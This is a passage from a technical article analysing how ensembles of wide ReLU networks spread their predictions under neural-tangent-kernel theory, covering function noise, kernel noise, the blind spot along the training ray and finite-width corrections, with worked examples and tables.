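| 60° | 0.47 | 0.648 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.924 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
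| 120° | −0.03 | 1.007 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is the distance from $x$ to the training ray, the half-line from the origin through the training point. At every angle, the ensemble's standard deviation is within about 7 percent of this distance. So the ensemble measures distance from the data, but to the whole ray rather than to the training point itself.

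At 120° the variance is slightly higher than before training. A member that starts too high at $x_1$ probably starts too high at $x$ as well, but because $q$ is negative, lowering its output at $x_1$ raises its output at $x$ a little further. The excess peaks at only about 1 percent, near 135°, so it hardly matters here, but it shows that training on more data can increase disagreement. The posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, by contrast, never exceeds its prior variance.

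### The blind spot along the training ray

In the first row of the table, the variance is zero for every $r$. It therefore cannot distinguish the only training point from any other input on this ray, whether that input is nearby or a thousand times further out.

Multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Every network that outputs $y_1$ at $x_1$ therefore outputs $1000\,y_1$ at $1000\,x_1$, so ensemble members that agree at $x_1$ also agree at $1000\,x_1$. This is true at any width and for any training method, so it is not an artefact of the infinite-width theory. If the networks receive raw pixel values, making a photograph ten times brighter multiplies the input, and therefore every member's output, by ten.

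Adding layers doesn't help, because the NTK of a bias-free ReLU network of any depth is the product of the two inputs' norms and a function of the angle between them, as *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* (2021) describes. *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021) makes a similar observation about the kernel of a single ReLU layer. The functions of such a kernel have the form $\|x\|\,g(x/\|x\|)$, so their values on the unit sphere determine them everywhere. If there is training data in nearly every direction, the ensemble members can agree closely on the whole sphere, and the variance relative to $r^2$ is then small at any distance.

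Prediction variance is also low near the origin. Every bias-free network outputs zero at the origin, so the variance there is zero even without training. An input of norm 0.1 directly opposite the training point has variance 0.01, compared with 0.230 for an input of norm 1 only 30° from the training point. Practitioners often subtract the average training input from all inputs, which puts the average at the origin. A bias-free ensemble would then have zero variance on the average of many photographs, even though that average is a grey blur that looks like none of them.

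*A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) relates this special role of the origin to the symmetries of the kernel. Rotating all inputs together leaves the ReLU kernel unchanged, but shifting them together does not. For example, if the training point is $(1,0)$ and the test input is $(2,0)$, the variance is zero. Adding 1 to the second coordinate of both moves them to $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. The distance between them is the same, but they now lie on different rays from the origin, and the variance is 0.48.

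### What biases change

Giving each hidden unit a bias $b_i$ is equivalent to adding an input coordinate that always equals 1, because $w_i\cdot x + b_i$ is the inner product of $(w_i,b_i)$ and $(x,1)$. If the biases also start as standard normal draws, the formula above applies to the extended inputs. The points $(x_1,1)$ and $(r x_1,1)$ lie on different rays unless $r=1$, so the exact blind spot disappears. As $r$ grows, the angle between them approaches 45° and the variance approaches $0.44\,r^2$.

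Biases that start at zero also remove the blind spot if they are trained. They don't affect the initial function, but gradient descent can use them to correct it. Suppose each hidden unit and the output have such a bias. To fit the label at $x_1$, each member then makes half of the correction through its weights and half through its biases. Along the ray, the weights' half grows in proportion to $r$ and the biases' half stays constant, so the correction at $r x_1$ is $(1+r)/2$ times the correction at $x_1$. The initial error is $r$ times as large as at $x_1$, so the standard deviation of what remains is $|r-1|/2$.

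| Biases | Variance at $r=0.5$ | at $r=2$ | at $r=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden and output biases, starting at zero | 0.06 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Hidden biases only, starting as standard normal draws | 0.12 | 0.48 | 36 |

Even with random biases, the variance at $r=10$ is 36 along the training ray but about 91 at a right angle to it. Ranking distant inputs of the same norm by variance therefore still identifies those in familiar directions as more familiar.

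The variance grows in proportion to $r^2$ because of the way ReLU networks extrapolate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained in the NTK regime approaches a linear function along every ray from the origin. Its slope differs from the final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/r$. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with a coefficient of determination above 0.99. Each ensemble member's predictions therefore come to follow a nearly straight line with its own slope, so the gaps between the lines grow in proportion to $r$ and the variance in proportion to $r^2$.

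### Correct and incorrect predictions with the same variance

An example with four training points shows how little the variance has to do with the actual error. The points lie in the plane at distance 1 from the origin, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. After the bias-free network is trained on them, the variance at distance $r$ from the origin, halfway between two neighbouring directions, is $0.11\,r^2$, compared with $0.44\,r^2$ at 45° from a single training point. At $r = 10$, the standard deviation there is 3.3.

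Suppose the labels come from a linear function, such as the first coordinate of the input. Xu and colleagues prove that the NTK then recovers the function exactly from four such points, everywhere in the plane. At distance 10 in the 45° direction, the mean of an infinite ensemble is 7.07, which is correct. If the labels instead come from the squared distance to the origin, they all equal 1, and the mean at the same input is 8.8, while the correct value is 100. The standard deviation is 3.3 in both cases, although the error is zero in the first and 91 in the second.

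This is not necessarily a defect for OOD detection, because the input is ten times further from the origin than any training point, and a detector should perhaps flag it whether or not the prediction is right. But two standard deviations around the mean are not a reliable error band for extrapolation.

### The inductive bias of function noise

A learning method's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some solutions over others when the data allow several. Function noise also gives an ensemble a built-in measure of which inputs are far from the training data. According to He and colleagues, the limiting NTK depends on choices that include the activation function, the depth, and the variances of the initial weights and biases. The NNGP kernel depends on the same choices. Once the designer has made them, the locations of the training inputs determine which other inputs count as far away.

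Changing the activation function can reverse the ranking of inputs by variance. In a bias-free ReLU network, the direction opposite the training point keeps all of its initial variance. If we replace the ReLU with the hyperbolic tangent, every network satisfies $f(-x)=-f(x)$. All members that fit the label $y_1$ at $x_1$ then output $-y_1$ at $-x_1$, so the variance at the opposite point is zero. The hyperbolic tangent also levels off for large inputs, so the variance along a ray approaches a finite limit instead of growing with $r^2$. The variance therefore hardly distinguishes distant inputs from very distant ones.

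In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, $f(x)-f(-x)$ is always a linear function of $x$, because $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$. The four training points above determine this linear function completely, so adding a fifth at 45° also fixes the output at 225°, although no training point lies in that direction. The variance at 225° falls from $0.11\,r^2$ to zero. Bietti and Mairal find the same restriction in the kernel, which gives zero weight to families of patterns on the sphere, and note that biases may remove it.

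Depth changes how the variance depends on the angle. For one training point and no biases, adding a second hidden layer lowers the variance from $0.92\,r^2$ to $0.83\,r^2$ at 90° and from $1.00\,r^2$ to $0.94\,r^2$ at 180°. As the number of layers grows, the initial outputs at any two inputs of equal norm become almost perfectly correlated. The coefficient $q$ tends to $\tfrac14$ at every angle except zero, so the variance tends to $(1-\tfrac14)^2 r^2 = 0.56\,r^2$. For very deep and even wider networks of this kind, the variance would therefore be nearly the same in every direction outside the training data, however close to the training point. The convergence is slow, though, and networks of ordinary depth are far from this limit.

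In a bias-free ReLU network, changing the variance of all initial weights multiplies $K$ and $\Theta$ by constants. $Q$ stays the same and every predictive variance changes by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC don't change. The scale of the biases relative to the weights does affect the ranking. In the one-point example, shrinking the biases to a tenth of their size reduces the variance far out along the training ray from $0.44\,r^2$ to about $0.01\,r^2$, while inputs in other directions keep most of their variance. The bias scale can therefore determine whether the detector flags an input that is too large.

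### The star-shaped toy problem

Kobayashi and colleagues plotted the variance for a small regression problem in the plane. The training inputs form a star shape and are split into two groups, and the networks learn to output 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The ensemble has 300 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and trained in linearised form. An ensemble of this size typically misestimates the variance at an input by about 8 percent, compared with 70 percent for an ensemble of five.

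At a width of 512, the kernel still differs between seeds. To isolate function noise, they first averaged the kernels of all members and then computed each trained function from its own $f_0$ and the average kernel:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \bar Q(x)\,\big(Y-f_0(X)\big), \qquad \bar Q(x) = \bar\Theta(x,X)\,\bar\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

This is a shared-kernel ensemble, and its variance follows the infinite-width formula with the average kernels in place of their limits.

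On the resulting map, the variance is low near the training points and increases with distance from them. The variance from kernel noise instead depends on the angle to the data. The colour scales in Kobayashi and colleagues' plots extend to about 0.11 for function noise and about 0.13 for the full variance, so function noise accounts for most of the variance in this problem.

Biases can explain why ordinary distance matters here, although distance along the training ray didn't matter in the one-point example. The plotted region reaches only about 0.4 from the origin along each axis. If the hidden biases start as standard normal draws, as in the general set-up of Kobayashi and colleagues, then the extended inputs $(x,1)$ all have norms close to 1 and point in similar directions. The angle between two of them is roughly the distance between the original points. For the same network, the variance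 would therefore depend on distance near the origin, but mostly on direction and norm far from it.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the formula for a single training point in the plane with 100 linearised networks of width 512, and the measured variance map matched the calculated one. Both experiments use two input dimensions and one hidden layer. In the star experiment, the evidence that variance follows distance is a visual comparison. In high-dimensional data such as images, distance from the training points is harder to picture and less clearly related to what people would call unfamiliar inputs.

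## Variance from the random kernel

At finite width, every ensemble member has its own kernel as well as its own initial function, because an average over finitely many random units never exactly equals the expected value. Write $\hat\Theta$ for one network's kernel at initialisation and $\hat Q(x)=\hat\Theta(x,X)\,\hat\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ for the coefficients it produces. Linearised training then ends at

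$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \hat Q(x)\,\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

In a centred ensemble, which subtracts every member's initial function, only $\hat Q(x)\,Y$ remains. All members start at exactly zero, but their predictions still differ after training. For the bias-free ReLU network with one training point $x_1$ and a test input of norm 1 at 60° from it, one member might have $\hat\Theta(x,x_1)=0.94$ and $\hat\Theta(x_1,x_1)=2.00$, and another might have 1.00 and 1.90. If the label is 1, both members output 1 at the training point, but 0.47 and 0.53 at the test input. If the label is 10, their outputs at the test input are 4.7 and 5.3.

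### Why the exact variance is infinite

Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the variance of $\hat Q(x)\,Y$ over all seeds diverges. A few seeds give a nearly singular matrix $\hat\Theta(X,X)$, which makes the coefficients for those seeds enormous.

The one-point example shows how rare such seeds can be. Suppose that exactly one hidden unit is active at the training point, and that the test input is at 90°. Let $a$ be the unit's output weight, $z$ its input at $x_1$, and $z'$ its input at $x/r$, where $r$ is the norm of $x$. Then

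$$\hat Q(x) = r\,\frac{z\,\max(0,z')}{z^2+a^2}.$$

If $z$ and $a$ are both close to zero, this ratio is huge, and the average of its square is infinite. At width 512, however, the probability that only one unit is active at $x_1$ is $512/2^{512}$, which is less than $10^{-150}$, so no practitioner will ever see such a network. The infinite variance is correct but useless for describing real ensembles.

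### The delta method

The delta method approximates the variance of a function of a noisy quantity by the variance of the function's first-order Taylor expansion around the quantity's mean. For example, if $B$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.15, then $1/B$ is about $\tfrac12-\tfrac14(B-2)$ near the mean, so its standard deviation is about 0.04. The expansion stays finite even if $B$ has a tiny chance of being close to zero.

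Kobayashi and colleagues apply this to $\hat Q$. Let $\bar\Theta$ be the average kernel over seeds at the actual width and $\bar Q(x)=\bar\Theta(x,X)\,\bar\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$. To first order,

$$\hat Q(x)-\bar Q(x) \approx D(x)\,\bar\Theta(X,X)^{-1}, \qquad D(x)=\hat\Theta(x,X)-\bar Q(x)\,\hat\Theta(X,X).$$

The only inverse left is that of the average kernel, which is the same for every seed. $D(x)$ has mean zero and a finite variance.

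Kernel noise causes lasting disagreement only when it changes the kernel's values relative to one another. If one member's kernel is 10 percent larger than average at every pair of inputs, then $D(x)=0$, and that member trains 10 percent faster but ends at the same function.

Kobayashi and colleagues justify replacing the infinite variance with a finite one by considering the variance that an experimenter would measure with a fixed number of networks, say ten. As width grows, the distribution of this sample variance approaches the one that the limiting distribution gives. The rare singular seeds affect the theoretical variance but practically never the measured one.

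The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, where the kernel is an average of independent terms and the central limit theorem applies. The argument for deeper networks is informal. With one hidden layer, the kernel-noise part of the output, multiplied by $\sqrt h$, approaches the inner product of two independent Gaussian vectors, one from the kernel and the other from $Y-f_0(X)$. This product is not Gaussian, so the outputs of a finite-width ensemble are only approximately Gaussian. The outputs of a centred ensemble become Gaussian because $Y$ is constant.

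### Splitting the variance into parts

Inserting the expansion into the formula for the trained network gives

$$f(x) \approx \underbrace{f_0(x)+\bar Q(x)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big)}_{\text{function noise}} + \underbrace{D(x)\,\bar\Theta^{-1}Y}_{\text{kernel noise}} - \underbrace{D(x)\,\bar\Theta^{-1}f_0(X)}_{\text{both}},$$

where $\bar\Theta^{-1}$ is short for $\bar\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$. The variance becomes

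$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \approx V_{\text{func}}+V_{\text{kern}}+V_{\text{int}}+V_{\text{cov}}+V_{\text{res}}.$$

| Term | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $V_{\text{func}}$ | variance of a shared-kernel ensemble that uses $\bar\Theta$ | stays finite as width grows |
| $V_{\text{kern}}$ | $\mathrm{Var}[D(x)\,\bar\Theta^{-1}Y]$, approximately the variance of a centred ensemble | order $1/h$ |
| $V_{\text{int}}$ | $\mathrm{Var}[D(x)\,\bar\Theta^{-1}f_0(X)]$, the interaction variance | order $1/h$ |
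| $V_{\text{cov}}$ | covariance between the function-noise part and the rest | order $1/h$ |
| $V_{\text{res}}$ | everything else | order $1/h^2$ |

For networks with one hidden layer, the average NTK in $V_{\text{func}}$ equals its infinite-width limit exactly. In deeper ReLU networks this holds only when both inputs are the same, as Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) show in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. For two different inputs, the average differs from the limit by an amount of order $1/h$.

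The interaction term has the same form as the kernel-noise term, with the random initial outputs $f_0(X)$ in place of the labels. Each member corrects its own initial errors using its own slightly different coefficients.

$V_{\text{cov}}$ is harder to interpret. Matrix inversion is nonlinear, so the average of $\hat Q$ differs from $\bar Q$ by a shift of order $1/h$. If $f_0$ and the kernel were independent, this shift would be the only source of covariance, and the covariance could then have either sign. In the one-point example it is about $+0.006\,r^2/h$ at 30° and $-0.051\,r^2/h$ at 90°.

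The $1/h$ scaling assumes that the network is much wider than it is deep. According to *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the kernel's fluctuations in deep ReLU networks grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width, so doubling both doesn't reduce the kernel noise. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that kernel variance was small in shallow networks but grew strongly with depth when the initial weights were large. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) gives formulas for the kernel's mean and variance at finite depth and width, which fit measurements on real networks well.

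### The two noise sources are not independent

Kobayashi and colleagues assume that the kernel noise is uncorrelated with the initial function, but their proof uses full independence. In an ordinary network, the same random weights determine both.

The weaker condition does hold. Flipping the sign of every weight and bias in the last layer reverses $f_0$ but leaves the kernel unchanged. So for every seed there is an equally likely one with the same kernel and the opposite initial function. The correlation between $f_0$ and any kernel value is therefore zero. Leaving aside the singular seeds, the same symmetry gives an exact split of the variance:

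$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat Q(x)\,Y\big]}_{\text{centred ensemble}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_0(x)-\hat Q(x)f_0(X)\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{what remains of the initial function}} .$$

However, the initial function and the kernel are not independent, because a network initialised with large output weights tends to have both a larger initial function and larger kernel values.

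Guillen and colleagues calculate the joint statistics of two outputs and one kernel value and find that they depend on each other at order $1/h$, the same order as $V_{\text{kern}}$ and $V_{\text{int}}$. The independence assumption therefore omits covariance terms comparable in size to the terms it keeps. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary network has an additional covariance but don't try to calculate it in general.

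### Kernel noise with one training point

For a single training point with label $y$, the average of $\hat\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ is 2, so

$$V_{\text{kern}} = \frac{y^2}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat\Theta(x,x_1)-\bar Q(x)\,\hat\Theta(x_1,x_1)\big].$$

The appendix of Kobayashi and colleagues leaves out a factor $\sigma_w^2=2$ in the average kernel, so the constants below come directly from the definition of the network. For the bias-free ReLU network, each hidden unit contributes

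$$\frac{2}{h}\Big[\phi(z_i)\phi(z_i') + a_i^2\,(x\cdot x_1)\,\phi'(z_i)\phi'(z_i')\Big]$$

to $\hat\Theta(x,x_1)$, where $z_i=w_i\cdot x$ and $z_i'=w_i\cdot x_1$. At 90° the second part vanishes, and $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are independent. The remaining ingredients are then

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat\Theta(x,x_1)] = \frac{r^2}{h}\Big(1-\frac1{\pi^2}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat\Theta(x_1,x_1)]=\frac{12}{h},$$

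$$\mathrm{Cov}[\hat\Theta(x,x_1),\hat\Theta(x_1,x_1)]=\frac{4r}{\pi h},\qquad \bar Q(x)=\frac{r}{2\pi}.$$

Combining them gives

$$V_{\text{kern}} = \frac{y^2r^2}{4h}\Big(1-\frac1{\pi^2}+\frac3{\pi^2}-\frac4{\pi^2}\Big) = \frac{y^2r^2}{4h}\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi^2}\Big) \approx 0.199\,\frac{y^2r^2}{h}.$$

The same calculation at other angles gives:

| Angle | Function noise $/\,r^2$ | Kernel noise $\times\,h/(y^2r^2)$ |
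|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.230 | 0.317 |
| 60° | 0.648 | 0.438 |
| 90° | 0.924 | 0.199 |
| 120° | 1.007 | 0.106 |
| 150° | 1.006 | 0.165 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 0 |

Function noise rises with the angle and then levels off. Kernel noise peaks at about 53°, dips, rises again and falls to zero directly opposite the training point. No hidden unit of a bias-free network can be active at both $x_1$ and $-x_1$, so the kernel value between them is exactly zero for every seed. Every member of a centred ensemble therefore outputs 0 at $-x_1$. Their variance there is zero, so only function noise flags that input as unfamiliar.

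In this example $V_{\text{int}} = V_{\text{kern}}/y^2$, because the initial output at the training point, which has variance 1, replaces the label.

### Labels affect kernel noise

The variance from kernel noise is quadratic in the labels, so multiplying all labels by 10 multiplies $V_{\text{kern}}$ by 100. The variance from function noise doesn't depend on the labels. If all labels are zero, a centred ensemble fits them from the start and has zero variance at every input.

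The units of the labels can therefore change which inputs an ensemble flags. For an input of norm 1 at 60° from the training point, with width 512 and label 1, kernel noise adds less than 0.001 to a variance of 0.648. With label 32, $y^2/h$ equals 2, and kernel noise adds 0.88. The total at 60° is then about 1.52, compared with 1.00 at 180°, so the ensemble ranks the input at 60° as less familiar than the one directly opposite the training point. Rescaling the labels to have variance 1, as many practitioners do, keeps kernel noise small in wide networks.

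Kernel noise also depends on which training point has which label. Suppose two training points lie in opposite directions and have labels 2 and 0. No hidden unit is active at both, so their contributions to the kernel noise add. An input at 60° from the first point has a kernel-noise variance of $1.75\,r^2/h$, and one at 60° from the second has $0.43\,r^2/h$. Swapping the labels swaps these two variances. Function noise is the same at both inputs in either case.

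Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, reach the same conclusion by a different route. They follow centred networks with a fixed random kernel through training and derive an equation for the variance of the errors. Its driving term is the covariance of the kernel multiplied by the errors of the infinitely wide network, which start out equal to the labels. For one training example, the variance of the error at time $t$ is

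$$\frac{\kappa}{h}\,y^2\,t^2\,e^{-2\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the kernel's average value at that example and $\kappa/h$ its variance. In the one-point example, $\lambda=2$ and $\kappa=12$. The variance starts at zero, peaks at about $0.41\,y^2/h$ when $t=0.5$, and returns to zero as every member reaches the label. Members with larger kernels are simply ahead of the others for a while. The variance from function noise at the same point only ever falls. Stopping a centred ensemble early can thus leave disagreement on familiar inputs that would have disappeared with more training.

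To check the equation, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 500 ReLU networks of width 100 on ten random examples. The measured variance, summed over the training examples, followed the prediction closely.

### The toy picture

In the star-shaped toy problem, kernel noise varies with direction rather than with distance from the training points. In Kobayashi and colleagues' map, the colour scale reaches 0.027 for kernel noise, about a quarter of the value for function noise, and 0.00027 for the interaction.

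The formula for the kernel explains the dependence on direction. When the inputs are short and the hidden biases start at zero, the kernel is approximately

$$\hat\Theta(x,x') \approx 1+\frac{2}{h}\sum_i a_i^2\,\phi'(z_i)\phi'(z_i').$$

For the ReLU, $\phi'(z_i)$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise, which depends only on the input's direction. Kernel noise near the origin therefore depends only on angles. For one training point with label $y$, it is about $0.45\,y^2/h$ at 90° from the training point and $0.31\,y^2/h$ at 180°, so the trained biases remove the blind spot opposite that point.

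The tiny interaction variance also suggests that the biases start at zero, as the analytical formulas in the paper's appendix assume, and not as standard normal draws. With zero biases, the initial outputs near the origin are much smaller than the labels of 1 and −1, so the interaction is much smaller than the kernel noise. A random output bias of variance 1 would make the interaction and the kernel noise about equally large. Function noise still depends on distance when the biases start at zero, because the initial function grows with distance from the origin.

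In the one-point experiment of Kobayashi and colleagues, the measured map of kernel noise matched the calculated one, too.

### How the terms scale on images

To test the scaling with width, Kobayashi and colleagues trained linearised ensembles of 100 networks on 100 images from either MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, treating the task as regression with two classes. The fully connected networks had hidden layers of 64 to 1024 units and the convolutional ones had 32 to 256 channels, with two, three or five layers of weights.

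$V_{\text{kern}}$ and $V_{\text{int}}$ fell in proportion to $1/h$ and the residual in proportion to $1/h^2$. The deeper networks scaled in the same way, although the proof covers only one hidden layer. Kernel noise still contributed visibly to the total at fairly large widths.

The total variance in this test came from an artificial model that takes $f_0$ from one random initialisation and the kernel from another, to satisfy the independence assumption. The results support the Taylor expansion, but they don't show that the same terms add up to the total variance in an ordinary ensemble, where one initialisation supplies both.

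One hundred images is also a small dataset, and the expansion becomes less accurate as the dataset grows. Bordelon and Pehlevan study a simplified model, a two-layer linear network, and find that the total variance on the training set grows with the number of examples. The leading-order formula fails once the number of examples is comparable to the width.

Kernel noise can dominate the prediction error much earlier. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which centred networks were trained to fit polynomials, with 20 random initialisations for each of 20 training sets. Averaging over initialisations removed a growing share of the error as the training set grew. The training-set size at which initialisation caused half of the error was roughly proportional to the square root of the width. In this task, the error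 of an infinitely wide network falls as $1/P^2$ for $P$ examples, while the kernel's variance is of order $1/h$ for width $h$. The two are comparable when $P$ is of order $\sqrt h$, or a few dozen examples for a width of 1000.

### Why the parts exceed the whole

With larger datasets, the separate variances can add up to far more than the variance of the full ensemble. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these variances for linearised convolutional networks with 256 channels trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and for linearised fully connected networks of width 1024 trained on 50,000 MNIST images.

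| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | MNIST, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.400 | 0.05 |
| Function noise only | 1.277 | 0.23 |
| Kernel noise only | 0.106 | 0.01 |
| Interaction only | 0.443 | – |

On CIFAR-10 the three parts sum to 1.826, so the covariance and the residual together must be about −1.43. The covariance may not account for all of this, because with 1,000 images and 256 channels the residual may not be small. Either way, giving all members the same kernel more than tripled the variance, which can happen when the noise from random kernels partly cancels another source of noise.

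The exact split narrows down where the cancellation occurs, because it shows that networks remove their own initial functions much better with their own kernels than with the average kernel. Subtracting the centred ensemble's 0.106 from 0.400 leaves about 0.29 for what remains of the initial function when each network corrects it with its own kernel. With the average kernel, the remainder is 1.277, more than four times as large.

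Kobayashi and colleagues don't explain this, but one plausible reason is that a network's initial function is built from the same features as its kernel. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so

$$f_0(x) = \nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot v,$$

where $v$ contains the initial weights and biases of the last layer, and zeros for all other layers. Training with the network's own kernel removes the part of $v$ that lies in the span of the training gradients. What remains is

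$$f_0(x)-\hat Q(x)f_0(X) = \nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(v-Pv),$$

where $P$ is the projection onto that span. Every new training example can only shorten $v-Pv$. With as many independent gradients as weights, nothing would remain of the initial function. The average kernel combines the features of many networks, so it allows many more functions that agree with $f_0$ on the training inputs and differ elsewhere. It has less information about which of them is the right one.

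The one-point example shows the same effect on a small scale. At 90°, what remains of the initial function has variance $(0.924-0.446/h)\,r^2$ if the network uses its own kernel. With an independent network's kernel, the variance is $(0.924+0.149/h)\,r^2$, so using the network's own kernel lowers the variance and swapping in another raises it. With a single training point the difference is tiny at any realistic width, so the example supports the direction of the effect but not its size on 1,000 images. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with kernels swapped between networks would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the variance should rise well above 0.400, even though the ensemble would contain the same initial functions and kernels.

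## How much of the linear account survives ordinary training

The split into function noise, kernel noise and interaction describes linearised networks, whose gradients stay fixed during training. Ordinary training changes the gradients, and therefore the kernel. This change is small in a wide network, but so are the kernel noise and the interaction variance, which both shrink in proportion to $1/h$. Lee and colleagues proved that the outputs of the real and linearised networks differ by at most order $1/\sqrt h$. That difference could shift the ensemble's variance by order $1/\sqrt h$, which is much larger than either term in a wide network.

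### A bound on the nonlinear correction

Kobayashi and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by assuming that the kernel moves by at most order $1/h$ during training:

$$\sup_t \|\Theta_t-\Theta_0\| = O(1/h).$$

If the activation function is also smooth enough and the kernel matrix is invertible, then training on squared error gives, with high probability over the seed,

$$\sup_t |f_t(x)-f^{\text{lin}}_t(x)| \le C/h.$$

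The proof starts with the training examples. There, the errors of both networks decay exponentially, so a slightly different kernel has little time to drive them apart. With a learning rate of 1, the gap between the two networks' errors at time $t$ is at most

$$t\,\sigma_t\,e^{-(\lambda_0-\sigma_t)t}\,\|r_0\|,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the largest kernel change so far, $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix, and $r_0$ is the initial error. The gap at another input $x$ comes from adding up, over time, the effects of this difference and of the kernel's movement at $x$. The exponential keeps the sum finite, so the gap at $x$ is also of order $1/h$.

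To see what this means for the variance, write $\delta$ for the gap at the end of training. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \mathrm{Var}[f^{\text{lin}}] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[f^{\text{lin}},\delta] + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

Function noise gives $f^{\text{lin}}$ a spread of order 1, so the covariance can be of order $1/h$, the same order as the kernel noise and the interaction variance. The nonlinear correction therefore cannot come to dominate these terms as the network widens, but it can be as large as they are. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that there is no point in describing the linearised variance beyond order $1/h$.

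The correction to the variance is smaller for centred ensembles. They have no function noise, so the spread of $f^{\text{lin}}$ is only of order $1/\sqrt h$ and the correction is at most of order $h^{-3/2}$. In a wide enough centred ensemble, kernel noise therefore accounts for nearly all of the variance even after nonlinear training.

### An example with an exact solution

The correction can be exactly as large as the other two terms combined. Take a network with one hidden layer and no activation function,

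$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{i=1}^h a_i\,(w_i\cdot x),$$

where all weights start as standard normal draws. The output is linear in $x$ but not in the weights, because it multiplies $a_i$ by $w_i$. There is one training point $x_1$ of norm 1 with label $y$. Under gradient flow, the output $f$ and the kernel value $\Theta$ at this point obey

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\Theta\,(f-y), \qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt} = -\frac4h\,f\,(f-y).$$

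Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

$$\Theta_{\text{end}}^2 = \Theta_0^2+\frac4h\,(y^2-f_0^2).$$

The average of $\Theta_0$ is 2. If $f_0=0$ and the label is 10, the kernel grows by 9 percent at width 512 and by 1.2 percent at width 4096. With a label of 1, it grows by 0.1 percent at width 512.

Now take a test input $x$ of norm 1 at 90° from the training point. Each $a_i$ moves in proportion to $w_i\cdot x_1$, which itself moves in proportion to $a_i$. Part of every output weight's movement therefore feeds back on itself, and this multiplies the initial output $f_0(x)$ by about $1+(y-f_0(x_1))^2/(8h)$. Linearised training has no such feedback. To order $1/h$, the contributions to the variance at $x$ are:

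| Contribution | Formula | Value for $y=3$, $h=500$ |
|---|---|---|
| Function noise | $1$ | 1 |
| Kernel noise | $y^2/(4h)$ | 0.0045 |
| Interaction | $1/(4h)$ | 0.0005 |
| Nonlinear correction | $(y^2+1)/(4h)$ | 0.0050 |

The table omits the covariance between function noise and kernel noise, which is the same in both kinds of training. In a centred ensemble, nonlinear training lowers the variance by only about $3y^4/(64h^2)$, or 0.000015, compared with 0.0045 for kernel noise.

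### Proofs that the kernel moves by order 1/h

Kobayashi and colleagues write that earlier work had proved only a $1/\sqrt h$ bound on the kernel's movement, although experiments suggested $1/h$. In fact, Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, had already proved the faster rate under some conditions. They showed that the kernel changes at a speed of at most

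$$\frac{(1+t)\,(\ln h)^{C}}{h}$$

for some constant $C$.

The proof uses a chain of equations. The NTK determines how fast the outputs change, a third-order kernel determines how fast the NTK changes, a fourth-order kernel determines how fast the third-order one changes, and so on. Flipping the signs of the output weights flips the sign of the third-order kernel, so its average over seeds is zero at the start of training. Only a random remainder of order $1/h$ is left, which is smaller than the simple estimate of $1/\sqrt h$ behind the older bound. The fourth-order kernel is of order $1/h$, so the third-order kernel cannot grow quickly. In the example above, the third-order kernel at the training point is $4f/h$, which is small and has the same sign as the output.

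Huang and Yau assume a smooth activation function and require any small group of training inputs to be linearly independent. Their bound covers training times that grow with the width $h$, but more slowly than $\sqrt h$. For a fixed dataset, that is long enough in practice, because the error decays exponentially and the kernel stops changing once the error is gone. However, their guarantee of exponential decay requires a width of at least order $n^3$ for $n$ training examples, and $n^3$ is 125 million for 500 examples.

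*Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) derives the $1/h$ rate from a conjecture about how averages over random weights scale with width. It also covers training on random batches of examples, and its measurements agree with the rate.

The assumption that the activation function is smooth affects how fast the kernel's change shrinks with width $h$. Suppose a bias-free ReLU network has one training point, and training pushes a unit's input at that point below zero. The unit then has no gradient there and can never switch back on. If a network of width 10,000 has to change its output by 1, about one unit in a thousand switches off, and the kernel value at the training point falls by only about 0.0045 out of 2. In general, the drop is about $0.45\,|y-f_0|/\sqrt h$, so the kernel still becomes constant at infinite width, but more slowly than the assumed $1/h$ rate. Kobayashi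 and colleagues used softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, in their image experiments and report that it behaved similarly to the ReLU.

### Weaker bounds for classifiers and whole distributions

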